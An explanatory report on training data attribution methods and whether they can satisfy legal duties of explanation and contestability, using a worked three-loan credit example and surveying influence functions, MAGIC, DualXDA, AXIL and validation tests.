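# Whether training data attribution can satisfy legal duties to explain and to allow challenge

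## What training data attribution is and what the law asks of an explanation

Training data attribution (attribution for short) is a group of methods for estimating how much each item in a machine-learning model's training data affected a particular output. Developers use it to find faulty data and to study how large models behave. It may also have legal uses, because lenders, employers and public bodies that use such models to help make decisions about people often owe those people an explanation, and authors who suspect a model of copying their work want to know where its output came from.

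Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. The bank could cite facts about the applicant, such as having only two years in the current job and a large credit card balance. It could also explain that its model learned to predict default from the records of thousands of earlier borrowers, and that the records of certain borrowers who defaulted raised this applicant's risk score. Both answers can be true. Training data attribution produces the second, and it is not obvious that a legal duty to explain the decision refers to this kind of answer.

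### How a past loan can affect a new decision

The bank starts with a file of past loans. Each entry is a training record, meaning one item the model learns from. In this case, a record contains a borrower's income, debts and length of employment, together with the outcome of the loan. For other models, it may be a past job application, a text or an image. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program uses the formula to predict the outcome of each loan, measures how wrong the predictions are (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times. With most kinds of model, the bank could then delete the file and the model would still work. The parameters result from all the records together, and nobody can tell by reading the finished formula which records contributed to a given refusal.

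The standard way round this is to imagine a record gone. Influence is the change in an output that would follow if the bank left one training record out and trained the model again. If *f*(*x*) is the risk score for applicant *x*, and *f*₋ᵢ(*x*) is the score from a model trained without record *i*, then

influence of record *i* on applicant *x* = *f*₋ᵢ(*x*) − *f*(*x*)

Suppose the model puts the applicant's risk of default at 62%, but would have put it at 61% without one particular defaulted loan in its training data. That loan's influence is minus one percentage point, because removing it lowers the estimate by one point. A loan that was repaid will often have lowered the estimate, so a full attribution contains records that helped the applicant as well as records that hurt.

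*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) defines influence through the loss, which measures how far a prediction falls from the true answer. That works in a laboratory, but there is no true answer for a refused applicant, because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. A lender would have to measure the change in the score instead. Every attribution involves choices like this one. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduces them to three: which behaviour of the model to account for, what to trace it to (single records, groups of records or whole datasets), and how to measure influence. Two competent analysts could choose differently and give the same applicant different lists of influential data.

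Retraining once for every record takes too much computation for all but small models, so practitioners estimate influence instead. They often use an influence function, a formula that approximates influence without retraining by using gradients and curvature (how the loss changes as the parameters move).

### Four kinds of example, and the feature-based alternative

An example-based explanation is any explanation that shows cases instead of factors. The term covers at least four different things, which Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, separate by how the example relates to the person's case and to the model. For the refused applicant they come out like this:

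| Kind of example | What the applicant would see | Why this record and not another |
|---|---|---|
| Influential record | The past loans whose removal would have changed the applicant's score most | It affected the model |
| Similar case | The past borrowers most like the applicant | It resembles the applicant |
| Typical case (prototype) | A borrower who stands for the usual defaulter | It represents a group |
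| Counterfactual case | The past borrower most like the applicant whom the model would have approved | It resembles the applicant but falls on the other side of the line |

People often confuse influential records with similar cases. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, illustrate attribution with a bank that tells an applicant that similar applicants in the training data had defaulted. As attribution, that statement is correct only if those applicants' records influenced the model, and they may not have. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, point out that removing the training items most like a query need not change the output much. They cite an image experiment in which methods based on resemblance found more similar-looking pictures than repeated retraining did, but were worse at predicting the effect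 of removal. In the bank example, a near twin of the applicant can have almost no influence if the model learned the same pattern from hundreds of other borrowers. A bank that shows the twin is giving a similar-case explanation, which shows the records most like the person's own, whether or not they affected the model.

Resemblance is itself ambiguous. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to lay users, defines a similar example by its features alone, so the model may have reached the same decision on that example or a different one. The viewer also may not see what makes two examples similar. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, where the person notices the colour but the model relied on the shape.

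Typical cases are even less connected to the model. Researchers usually pick them from the data without using the model, so an example of a typical defaulter reflects the bank's lending history and may reveal nothing about how the bank now decides.

A counterfactual case is a real past borrower, whereas a counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about the applicant for the decision to change. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had been in the job for five years. Influence also depends on a hypothetical change, but to the training data. An applicant can stay longer in a job but can't act on learning that the score would have been lower without a stranger's loan in the training data, though they might be able to argue about it.

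Feature-based explanations differ from all four because they identify which facts about the person affected the decision, and by how much. In the loan example of Fresz and colleagues, short employment counted most heavily against the applicant and an income of €75,000 most heavily in favour. These methods take the trained model as given and look for the facts about the applicant to which it responded, whereas attribution takes the applicant as given and looks for the training data behind the response. Neither can replace the other. If clerks had wrongly marked a batch of loans to new employees as defaults, a feature-based explanation would correctly show that short employment counted against the applicant, but it would not reveal the error. An attribution might return the mislabelled loans without showing that employment mattered.

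### Four legal demands

Laws that seem to require "explanation" or "transparency" in fact make several separate demands, with different recipients.

An explanation duty is a legal duty to tell the person affected by a decision how or why the decision-maker reached it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places this duty on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, places it on the deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system. US law requires an adverse action notice when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, or when a consumer report leads to a refusal. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, stresses that Article 86 binds the deployer and not the provider, the company that supplied the system. This makes attribution harder to use, because a bank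 that buys its scoring model from a vendor must give the explanation, while the vendor may hold the training records.

A right to contest goes further than a right to an explanation, because it lets the person have the decision challenged and reconsidered. Article 22(3) of the GDPR grants this right, along with the right to have a human step in, for certain decisions that a machine makes alone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let the person use these rights. In practice, though, an applicant may understand a refusal perfectly and still find nothing in it to dispute.

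Documentation for an authority differs from an explanation for an applicant because its reader is an expert with powers of inspection. An authority may be able to examine the training data, which an applicant normally cannot. The AI Act requires this documentation through its rules on technical documentation and automatic logging, which will bind providers of credit-scoring and other listed high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, count the instructions that a provider must give to deployers as a separate layer of duty.

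Finally, copyright law requires an author or publisher who sues for infringement to prove copying. This proof is evidence that one side offers against the other, not an explanation of a decision. Membership inference, attribution and memorisation are easy to confuse in such a dispute. Membership inference tries to establish whether a work was in the training data. Attribution estimates whether the work affected a given output. Memorisation means that a model has stored a training item closely enough that someone can get the model to reproduce it. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. Such a summary may help to show that a work was in the data, but not that it affected any output.

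Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act names training data attribution as a required or sufficient method of explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act, as shown on the AI Act Service Desk's page and consolidated to July 2026, calls for "clear and meaningful explanations" but mentions no method. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) observed in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, that the article gives companies no detailed instructions on how to comply. Mahale, who writes about chains of AI steps rather than training data, concludes from the Act's documentation rules that it "nowhere sets attribution of an output to an internal cause" as the standard to meet. Scholars who match explanation methods to the Act have also mostly considered methods other than training data attribution. None of the ten that Sovrano and colleagues scored against the Act is an attribution method.

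The law's silence on attribution does not prohibit it, though. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers any evidence that helps people understand how a decision came about, including evidence that today's standard techniques don't provide. That reading would leave room for attribution, but it is only a scholarly argument.

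### Six questions for judging an explanation

With no approved method to point to, someone who must produce an explanation, or judge one, has to test it on its merits.

An explanation can be accurate and still not provide what the law requires. Under the GDPR, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the person must be able to understand which of their own personal data the decision-maker used and how, and a court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation fits that description rather well, but attribution would give a loan applicant a list of other people's loans, which does not. In a copyright case the position is nearly reversed, because the dispute is about the source of the output.

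An explanation should be true of the model. Sovrano and colleagues call this faithfulness, meaning that the explanation includes everything that really affected the output and nothing that didn't. Attribution has trouble including everything. When a hundred thousand loans have shaped the parameters, a list of ten leaves out nearly all of them. One response is to change the model. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, feed a neural network's internal representation of a case into a simple method, such as a vote among the most similar training records, so that each decision rests on a known set of records. The explanation can then be exact if the person sees the whole set. If the vote counts many records and the person sees only a few, the majority of those few may even support the opposite decision.

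The records that look influential may change when the lender retrains the model, because training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the program takes the records. Two runs on the same file can also yield equally good models that disagree about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Feature-based explanations can be unstable too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which concerns rankings of features rather than training records, reports that when features are correlated, the "most important feature" can differ between training runs. An unstable explanation might still be true of the model that made the decision, but an applicant could fairly object that a reason is weak if it disappears when the model is retrained.

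The GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible, which a complex formula is not. The past cases that attribution provides look simpler, but the reader still has to work out what they have in common and why it mattered. Fresz and colleagues, discussing company directors who must check a model's advice, suggest that attributions may need too much interpretation and may not be specific enough to the decision. There is also little sign that anyone designed attribution for the people a decision affects. When Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners about what they might need attribution for, model developers emerged as the key users.

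Another test is whether the lender may disclose the explanation. A feature-based explanation mostly gives applicants facts about themselves. An attribution consists of records about other people and may contain trade secrets. For this reason, Fresz and colleagues advise against showing affected people other people's data. A lender could still compute an attribution and show it to a regulator or a judge, or give the applicant only a summary. But a summary is a different explanation and has to pass the other tests again.

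A person who contests a decision needs something to dispute, such as a wrong fact about themselves, a criterion the lender had no right to use, or bad data behind the model. Feature-based explanations work well for wrong facts, while attribution is most likely to help with bad data. Su and colleagues look for the training records whose removal would reverse a decision. If one of those records shows a default that never happened, the applicant has an argument that no list of features would have supplied. But when the records are all correct, the applicant learns only that other people failed to repay their loans and has no bad data to dispute.

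## Producing an attribution for a single decision

An attribution for one refused applicant involves choosing the output, the records, the method and how many records to show. Deng and colleagues identified the first three of these choices.

### The output and the records

The score behind a decision is easier to attribute than the decision itself. Removing one past loan from a large file will almost never turn a refusal into an approval, but it will always change the score a little, so the lender can rank records by how much removing each one changes it.

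The lender also has to say what a positive number means, because methods differ and an applicant who reads only "positive influence" can't tell which meaning applies. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a record a positive value if removing it would make the prediction less accurate, which suits a search for faulty data. A past loan that raised the risk score of someone who later defaulted therefore gets a positive value. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) gives a positive value to evidence for whichever outcome the analyst is explaining, so a loan that supported a refusal would be positive when the analyst is explaining that refusal.

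Because training involves chance, most attribution methods estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) observes that people often want to know about one specific model instead. It fixes every source of chance, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the records, so that only the data can change the result. A refused applicant is asking about the specific model that refused the loan, so the lender has to keep those settings from the original training run to be able to answer.

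If the applicant suspects one branch or one data supplier, the lender should test that whole group of loans. Otherwise, individual loans are the obvious records to rank. A model may also learn in stages. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) traced a language model's outputs only to the 2,048 texts used to fine-tune it (to adapt an already trained model), so the ranking could not include any earlier training data. A bank that fine-tunes a vendor's model on its own loans would have the same gap in its ranking.

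A record can exist in more than one version. In *From XAI to XEE*, Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict who survived the *Titanic* and retrieved the three passenger records that most influenced one prediction. They traced one of these records back to the raw data and found that the passenger's age was missing and the preparation script had filled it in. An applicant who sees only the prepared version of such a record may dispute a value that nobody reported.

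### A refusal that depends on one past loan

Take a lender with only three past loans. It predicts the loss on a new loan, in thousands of euros, as θ times the number of loans the applicant already has, where θ is the model's only parameter. The first borrower had one existing loan and cost the lender 1. The second had two and also cost 1, and the third had three and cost 4. Written as pairs, the training records are (1,1), (2,1) and (3,4). Training picks the θ that makes the squared errors smallest, which for this model is

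θ = (1×1 + 2×1 + 3×4) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 15/14 ≈ 1.07

A new applicant has two loans, so the predicted loss is 2 × 15/14 ≈ 2.14. The lender's limit is 1.5, and it refuses.

To find the influence of the third loan, the lender leaves it out and retrains the model. Without (3,4), θ is 3/5, or 0.6. The predicted loss is then 1.2, so the lender grants the applicant's loan. The table gives the same calculation for each record, next to the estimate from the influence function derived below.

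| Record left out | Predicted loss after retraining | Influence | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2.15 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| (2,1) | 2.60 | +0.46 | +0.33 |
| (3,4) | 1.20 | −0.94 | −0.34 |

The second borrower is most like the applicant, and that borrower's record lowered the prediction. A similar-case explanation would show the applicant that this borrower had the same number of loans and cost the lender less than the limit, which would make the refusal look like a mistake.

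The separate influences of training points also don't necessarily sum to their joint influence. Leaving out both (2,1) and (3,4) lowers the prediction by only 0.14, although their separate influences sum to −0.49. Deng and colleagues note that methods for ranking groups often assume such sums are correct.

### Deriving the influence function

The influence function estimates the same change without retraining. Deng and colleagues give the general derivation. For a single parameter, it goes as follows.

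1. Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the model's loss on a training record *z* = (*x*, *y*), here ½(θ*x* − *y*)². Training minimises *L*(θ), the average of this loss over all *n* records. Call the resulting parameter θ̂.
2. Give record *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises *L*(θ) + εℓ(*z*; θ). With ε = 0 nothing changes, and with ε = −1/*n* the record drops out.
3. At a minimum the slope is zero, so *L*′(θ) + εℓ′(*z*; θ) = 0, where the dash means the slope with respect to θ. For this to stay true as ε moves away from zero, θ has to move at the rate −ℓ′(*z*; θ̂)/*H*. Here *H* is the curvature of *L* at θ̂, meaning how fast its slope changes.
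4. Assume that θ keeps moving at this rate all the way to ε = −1/*n*. Leaving out *z* then changes θ by about ℓ′(*z*; θ̂)/(*nH*).
5. Multiply by *f*′, the rate at which the applicant's predicted loss *f* changes with θ:

estimated influence = *f*′ × ℓ′(*z*; θ̂) / (*n* × *H*)

In a model with many parameters, each slope becomes a gradient (a list of slopes, one for each parameter), *H* becomes a matrix called the Hessian, and dividing by *H* becomes multiplying by its inverse.

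For the third loan, *f*′ is 2 because the applicant has two loans, ℓ′ is 3 × (3 × 15/14 − 4) ≈ −2.36, and *n* × *H* is 1² + 2² + 3² = 14. The estimate is therefore 2 × (−2.36)/14 ≈ −0.34. That would lower the predicted loss to 1.81, and the lender would still refuse the applicant. A lender that relied on this figure would wrongly tell the applicant that the third loan made no difference to the outcome.

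The error comes from step 4. The third record contributes 9 of the 14 in the denominator, a share (64%) that statisticians call its leverage. Removing that record reduces the denominator to 5, so θ moves much further than the formula predicts. Dividing by 5 instead of 14 gives the true influence of −0.94. The estimate also makes (2,1) and (3,4) look about equally important, when one matters twice as much as the other.

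Such gaps are smaller with large datasets and simple models. In an ordinary linear model, the leverages of all the records add up to the number of parameters, so with 50 parameters and 100,000 loans the average leverage is 1 in 2,000 and the typical estimate is off by about 0.05%. Ilyas and Engstrom describe influence-function estimates as near-perfect for convex models, whose loss has a single lowest point. These models include logistic regression, a traditional choice for credit scoring. But a borrower with very unusual figures can still have high leverage in a large file, and such borrowers are also likely to be near the top of the list.

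A counterfactual explanation of the same refusal is much shorter. With one existing loan instead of two, the predicted loss would have been 1.07 and the lender would have granted the loan. But this doesn't show that the refusal depended on a single past borrower, which someone looking for bad data would want to know.

### Methods for neural networks

Neural networks violate the assumptions behind the derivation. Their loss has many low points, training often stops before reaching one, and in some directions the curvature is zero or negative, so the Hessian has no usable inverse. Analysts usually add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature. Deng and colleagues report that the accuracy of the result is sensitive to this constant, and the constant is hard to choose without a known right answer to compare against.

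Attribution also takes a lot of computation. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, replaces it with a simpler structure that a computer can invert. *GraSS* compresses the gradients to save time and memory. TRAK also shrinks each gradient to a short list of numbers by random projection, and can average the results over several trained models. All three methods still need a gradient for every training record, but once the lender has stored those gradients, explaining the decision on another applicant takes little computation.

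Gradient tracing, or TracIn, does not use curvature. The developer saves copies of the model during training. For each copy, the method compares the gradient for a training record with the gradient for the applicant's case. If they point the same way, a training step on that record also moved the model's answer for the applicant. TracIn adds up these effects, giving more weight to larger training steps. Missier and colleagues used a version of it for their *Titanic* example. Its main drawback is the amount of stored data it needs, which in tests by Yolcu and colleagues was between 370 and 1,750 times as much as their own method needed.

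The representer point method retrains only the last layer of the network, with a penalty on large parameters, so that the output becomes a sum with one term per training record. Geertsema and Lu (2023) point out in *AXIL* that this works only if training has converged, and only for the raw output before the network turns it into a probability.

With datamodels, the most direct method, the developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts the applicant's score from which records were present. This stays close to the definition of influence but requires a great deal of retraining. Data Shapley, a related method, averages what a record adds across many subsets. As Geertsema and Lu note, it gives each record one value for the model's overall performance, so it doesn't help an applicant asking about a single decision.

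MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the exact effect of a tiny change in each record's weight by working backwards through the whole training run. It estimates the effect of removing records entirely by extrapolating linearly from that tiny change, so its accuracy falls as more data is removed. When 1% of the data was removed, its predictions correlated with the results of retraining at 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model, far higher than the correlations for TRAK and EK-FAC. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied the underlying technique to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

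Each MAGIC attribution takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the image classifier, that was about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single output. Those methods are faster for many outputs, because MAGIC has to start again for each one. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have small, predictable effects, and many standard procedures don't meet this requirement. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the attribution can't account for data used in those steps.

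Chen and colleagues tried to share the computation across many outputs. Their methods, MAGE and SPELL, measure combinations of outputs in each backward pass and reconstruct the individual attributions from these. MAGE is meant to recover the influence values themselves, and SPELL to predict the effects of removing data. For 500 images, SPELL's predictions from 50 passes had a correlation of 0.34 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.91 for MAGIC, which used a separate pass for each image. For a small language model, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.995. Doubling the passes to 100 raised SPELL's correlations to 0.45 for the images and 0.55 for the language model. So a lender with 500 refusals to explain can't yet get most of MAGIC's accuracy with a tenth of the passes. A lender that explains only the few decisions people ask about could run a separate pass for each.

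### Models that make attribution exact or sparse

The developer can also choose a model whose predictions are easy to trace to training records. A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the *k* most similar training records, for example by averaging their outcomes, so each of those records has a known weight and the rest have none. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends on only some of the records, called support vectors. The developer could delete the others and get the same boundary.

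Changing the model can change the decision, though. If the lender in the example used a single nearest neighbour, it would match the applicant with the second borrower, predict a loss of 1 and grant the loan. An exact attribution holds only for the model that produced it, so that model has to make the decisions.

Wrapper Boxes, from Su and colleagues, follow this principle, because the simple method that takes the network's internal representation as input also makes the prediction. Su and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour model, a decision tree and a clustering method in that role, on detecting toxic statements and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Across three language models, accuracy never changed by more than 3%, and with nearest neighbours it changed by less than 1%. The difference was statistically significant in 6 of 48 comparisons on toxic statements, 3 of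 which favoured the wrapper, and in 13 of 48 on sentence pairs.

However, accuracy can hide an important change. With two of the three language models, the decision tree's ability to catch toxic statements fell by about a tenth or more. In lending, the equivalent would be missing more of the borrowers who go on to default. The clustering version is also less useful than it looks, because it reduces the whole training set to two or three clusters. The exact explanation of any one decision is therefore an enormous group of records, and a large part of all other decisions have the same explanation.

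DualXDA, by Yolcu and colleagues, keeps the original network but explains its decisions through a substitute model, in which a support vector machine replaces the last layer. The substitute's output is a sum of contributions from certain training records, called support vectors. Each contribution is the record's fixed weight multiplied by the similarity between the network's internal representations of the record and the new case. After some preparation, an explanation took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds, whereas the original way of computing influence functions took 35 minutes for one animal photograph. Averaged over several quality tests, DualXDA ranked first among nine methods on the animal photographs, second on a set of small colour images and fourth on handwritten digits. The substitute agreed closely with the network, but if the network makes the decision, the explanation is still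 an approximation.

The second half of DualXDA helps explain why the listed records mattered by marking the parts of the training image and the new image that link the two. For a photograph of a wolf, the strongest evidence against "wolf" came from pictures of foxes, and the method traced this to the foxes' eyes and snouts. A lender would want the equivalent for loans, such as a note that a past default counted because both borrowers had been in their jobs for a short time. Yolcu and colleagues tested only images, so it is unclear whether the method works on loan files.

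### Small models that use tables

Most credit decisions, and probably most automated hiring scores, come from fairly small models that use tabular data about each person. Much of the difficulty described above is specific to large networks. If a model trains in a minute, the lender can use any fast method to rank the training records by estimated influence, then find the true influence of each of the top twenty by retraining without that record.

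Geertsema and Lu call gradient boosting the dominant method for data in tables. It adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The usual influence function doesn't apply to these models, because a tree's branching rules don't change smoothly. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) adapted it with two methods, LeafRefit and LeafInfluence. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) then adapted TracIn to create BoostIn, which did at least as well as earlier methods across 22 datasets and ran about ten thousand times faster.

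AXIL gives exact results for some of these models, but it measures the effect of correcting a record's outcome, whereas influence measures the effect of deleting the record. Geertsema and Lu show that a boosted model trained on squared error predicts a weighted sum of the outcomes in its training records, provided the trees keep their shape. The same is true of linear regression, so the three-loan example can illustrate the method. The weights there are 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7, and the prediction is 1/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 4 ≈ 2.14. If a clerk had entered the third loss as 4 when it was really 2, correcting it would lower the prediction by 2 × 3/7 to 1.29, and the lender would grant the loan. The effect of a correction is more relevant than the effect of a deletion to an applicant who says that a record is wrong.

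In retraining tests, the weights were also best at finding the records that mattered on 14 of 20 datasets and tied for best on 4 more. But the exact result doesn't cover boosted models trained with log-loss, the usual choice for predicting a yes-or-no outcome such as default. A lender can use AXIL if its model predicts the amount it will lose, but if the model predicts the probability of default, the lender would normally have to train it differently or switch to a random forest. The method does cover random forests, which average many separate trees.

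Tabular foundation models are a newer type of model that a developer trains in advance on many tables. For each prediction, the lender supplies the new application along with its own past loans as context. The lender can measure a past loan's influence without retraining, by removing the loan from the context and running the model again. TICDA avoids a separate run for each loan by fitting a simple linear model to the network's internal representations and applying the influence formula to the linear model. It took under three seconds on contexts of up to 4,096 records.

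Across 38 datasets, TICDA's ranking of records correlated with the effects of actually removing them at 0.79 for one foundation model and 0.67 for another. These rankings scored each record's effect on the prediction for that same record, which helps to find wrong labels. An applicant's question requires scoring effects on other cases, and when Benihaddadene and colleagues did this, the correlation for the second model was only 0.33. Removing every record in turn took hundreds of times longer than TICDA, but at these speeds that may still be less than an hour, which is fast enough for a single disputed refusal.

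### Large generative models

With a model that writes text or makes images, even the output is hard to define. A reply contains many words, each with its own probability. Analysts often attribute the probability of the whole reply or, as Chen and colleagues did, of a single next word or part of a word. Someone who complains about one sentence needs an attribution for that sentence. The training data is also vastly larger than a loan file. The language-model results for MAGIC and its successors all concern fine-tuning on limited sets of text, and three to five times the computation of a full training run is not feasible for a large commercial model.

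Searching the training data for material similar to the output takes far less computation. For text, this means finding passages with the same wording or meaning. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative AI Through Search-Based Data Influence Analysis* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent search for images, using a generator trained for the study on about 44,000 captioned pictures of fashion items. For each output, the method first finds the roughly 90 pictures whose captions best match the user's request, then compares these with the generated picture and treats the most similar tenth as the most influential.

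This search requires the training data or a good substitute, but no access to the inside of the model. It finds pictures that resemble the output, which doesn't establish that they influenced it. Aivalis and colleagues therefore retrained their generator without the pictures they had found, and its new outputs looked less like the originals. That is evidence that the pictures had some effect, but the search could have missed a picture that mattered more because its caption was unhelpful. Repeating the check on a commercial model would require retraining it.

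### How many records to show

How much a short list of records leaves out depends on the method. In Yolcu and colleagues' tests on animal photographs, DualXDA at its most selective setting placed practically all the influence in 0.1% of the training images, while other methods spread it much more widely. Shortening another method's list doesn't have the same effect. When Yolcu and colleagues limited the representer point method to as few records as DualXDA used, it no longer matched the network well. Su and colleagues suggest having the model itself draw on fewer records, so that the short list is complete, but this may make its predictions less accurate.

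The lender should also show records that favoured the applicant, because a list of only the past defaults that counted against the applicant would make a close decision look obvious. Yolcu and colleagues found that the total evidence against the class the network had chosen ranged from 54% to 99% of the total evidence for it, depending on the method. In the three-loan example, the lender should show (2,1) as well as (3,4).

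Stating how much of the score the listed records account for would also help. AXIL and DualXDA allow this because their contributions add up to the prediction, exactly for AXIL and approximately for DualXDA. Leave-one-out influences don't add up to the score, so a lender that uses them can't accurately say that ten loans account for 80% of a refusal.

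## Checking that an attribution is accurate and stable

An attribution is a prediction about how a model would change if it were retrained without certain examples. If a lender says ten past loans raised an applicant's risk score, an auditor can check this by retraining the model without those loans and seeing whether the score falls. A separate check is whether the same ten loans would top the list after another, equally good training run. Some methods do well on one of these checks and badly on the other.

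### Removing the listed records

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the top-ranked records and measure how much the applicant's score changes. The result means little unless the auditor also retrains the model without the same number of randomly chosen records, and retrains it on the full file with different seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices). If the score varies by two points between runs on identical data, a one-point drop after a single retraining could be due to chance.

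A variant called the brittleness test counts how many of the most influential records must be removed before the decision flips. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* uses it alongside other measures. If one method's ranking turns a refusal into an approval after 40 removals and another's needs 200, the first method has better identified the records the refusal depended on. This result is close to what an applicant wants to know, because it concerns the decision itself. But an applicant far outside the bank's limits may stay refused after thousands of removals, so a high count may be due to the case rather than the method.

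### The linear datamodelling score

Removing the top records tests only the top of the list. The linear datamodelling score, which *TRAK* (2023) introduced and which has become the standard measure in research, tests all the values together. For one applicant, the calculation goes like this:

1. Draw *M* random subsets of the training data, usually with half the records in each.
2. Retrain the model on each subset, ideally with several seeds, and average the applicant's scores.
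3. Predict the same scores from the attribution alone, by adding the estimated influences of the left-out records to the original score.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted score and by actual score, and compute the rank correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*M*(*M*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a subset's two ranks.

A score of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five subsets:

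| Subset | Predicted risk score | Risk score after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 59% | 61% | 1 | 2 |
| C | 65% | 63% | 4 | 3 |
| D | 64% | 66% | 3 | 4 |
| E | 69% | 70% | 5 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the score is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Although 0.8 is high, a random ordering of five subsets would score at least that well one time in 15.

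Training randomness also drags the score down. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for how far. Let ρ be the correlation that the auditor would find if there were no such randomness, *R* the number of retrainings per subset, and λ the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. Then

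expected correlation = ρ / √(1 + λ/*R*)

For a small image classifier, λ was typically 3.43. By this formula, even a perfect attribution would score below 0.5 with one retraining per subset and below 0.8 with five. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, λ was only 0.19, and a perfect attribution would reach about 0.9 with one retraining. A low score can therefore result from noise in the test rather than a poor attribution. To correct for this noise, Vary and colleagues retrain at least twice on each subset and estimate it from the differences. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. The reduction matters because such tests typically take hundreds or thousands of retrainings, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025).

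An attribution can also score 1 while getting the size of every effect wrong, because the score only measures whether the effects are in the right order. In the three-loan example, the influence function ranked the three removals correctly, so it would have scored 1, but it gave the wrong answer about whether the refusal depended on the third loan.

The score also depends on adding up individual values, which can't represent records that substitute for one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of records, where a behaviour appears only if the training data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Leaving out any one group changes nothing, so every group has zero influence. Leaving out groups 1 and 2 together removes the behaviour, but leaving out groups 1 and 3 doesn't. No set of values that add up can reproduce this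 pattern. Records from two bank branches with near-identical borrowers could substitute for each other in the same way, and an attribution would then assign no influence to either branch.

### Planted errors and similarity searches

An auditor can also plant records that should matter, usually by mislabelling some on purpose, and check whether the method returns them. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) mislabelled 20% of a set of handwritten digits and ranked every image by its influence on the model's prediction for that same image. A mislabelled image should rank high, because little else in the data supports its label. Their method, f-INE, measures how easily a statistical test could tell training with a record from training without it. It found about as many of the planted errors as TracIn, and on average about 4% more than influence functions and 14% more than TRAK.

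This test takes little compute because the model is trained only once, but it mostly measures how well a method finds odd records. A refused applicant needs to know which of other people's records affected the prediction about them. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports a test closer to that need. It added a test image of a car to the training data with the label "truck", then compared the estimated effect of removing it with the true effect on the model's prediction for the same car. Standard influence functions tended to underestimate the effect. A lender could run an equivalent test by adding a copy of the applicant's file to the training data, falsely marked as a default.

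The last comparison is with a plain similarity search. If removing the applicant's nearest neighbours from the training data changes the score as much as removing the "influential" loans, the attribution has taken extra computation without adding anything to a similar-case explanation.

### How the early doubts have fared

Three findings from 2021 to 2023 gave influence functions a poor reputation for neural networks. Basu and colleagues reported in 2021 that the estimates are fragile in deep networks, and Deng and colleagues recount that they are sensitive there to model size and training settings. In 2022 Bae and colleagues showed that the formula, as applied to neural networks, tracks a different quantity from leave-one-out influence. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls this quantity a proximal response. Roughly, it is how the finished model would shift if it had to fit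 one record less closely while staying near its present parameters and predictions. In 2023 Elisa Nguyen and co-authors found that training randomness can outweigh the effect of a single record, which Nguyen and colleagues later described as the "statistical insignificance" of removing one training sample.

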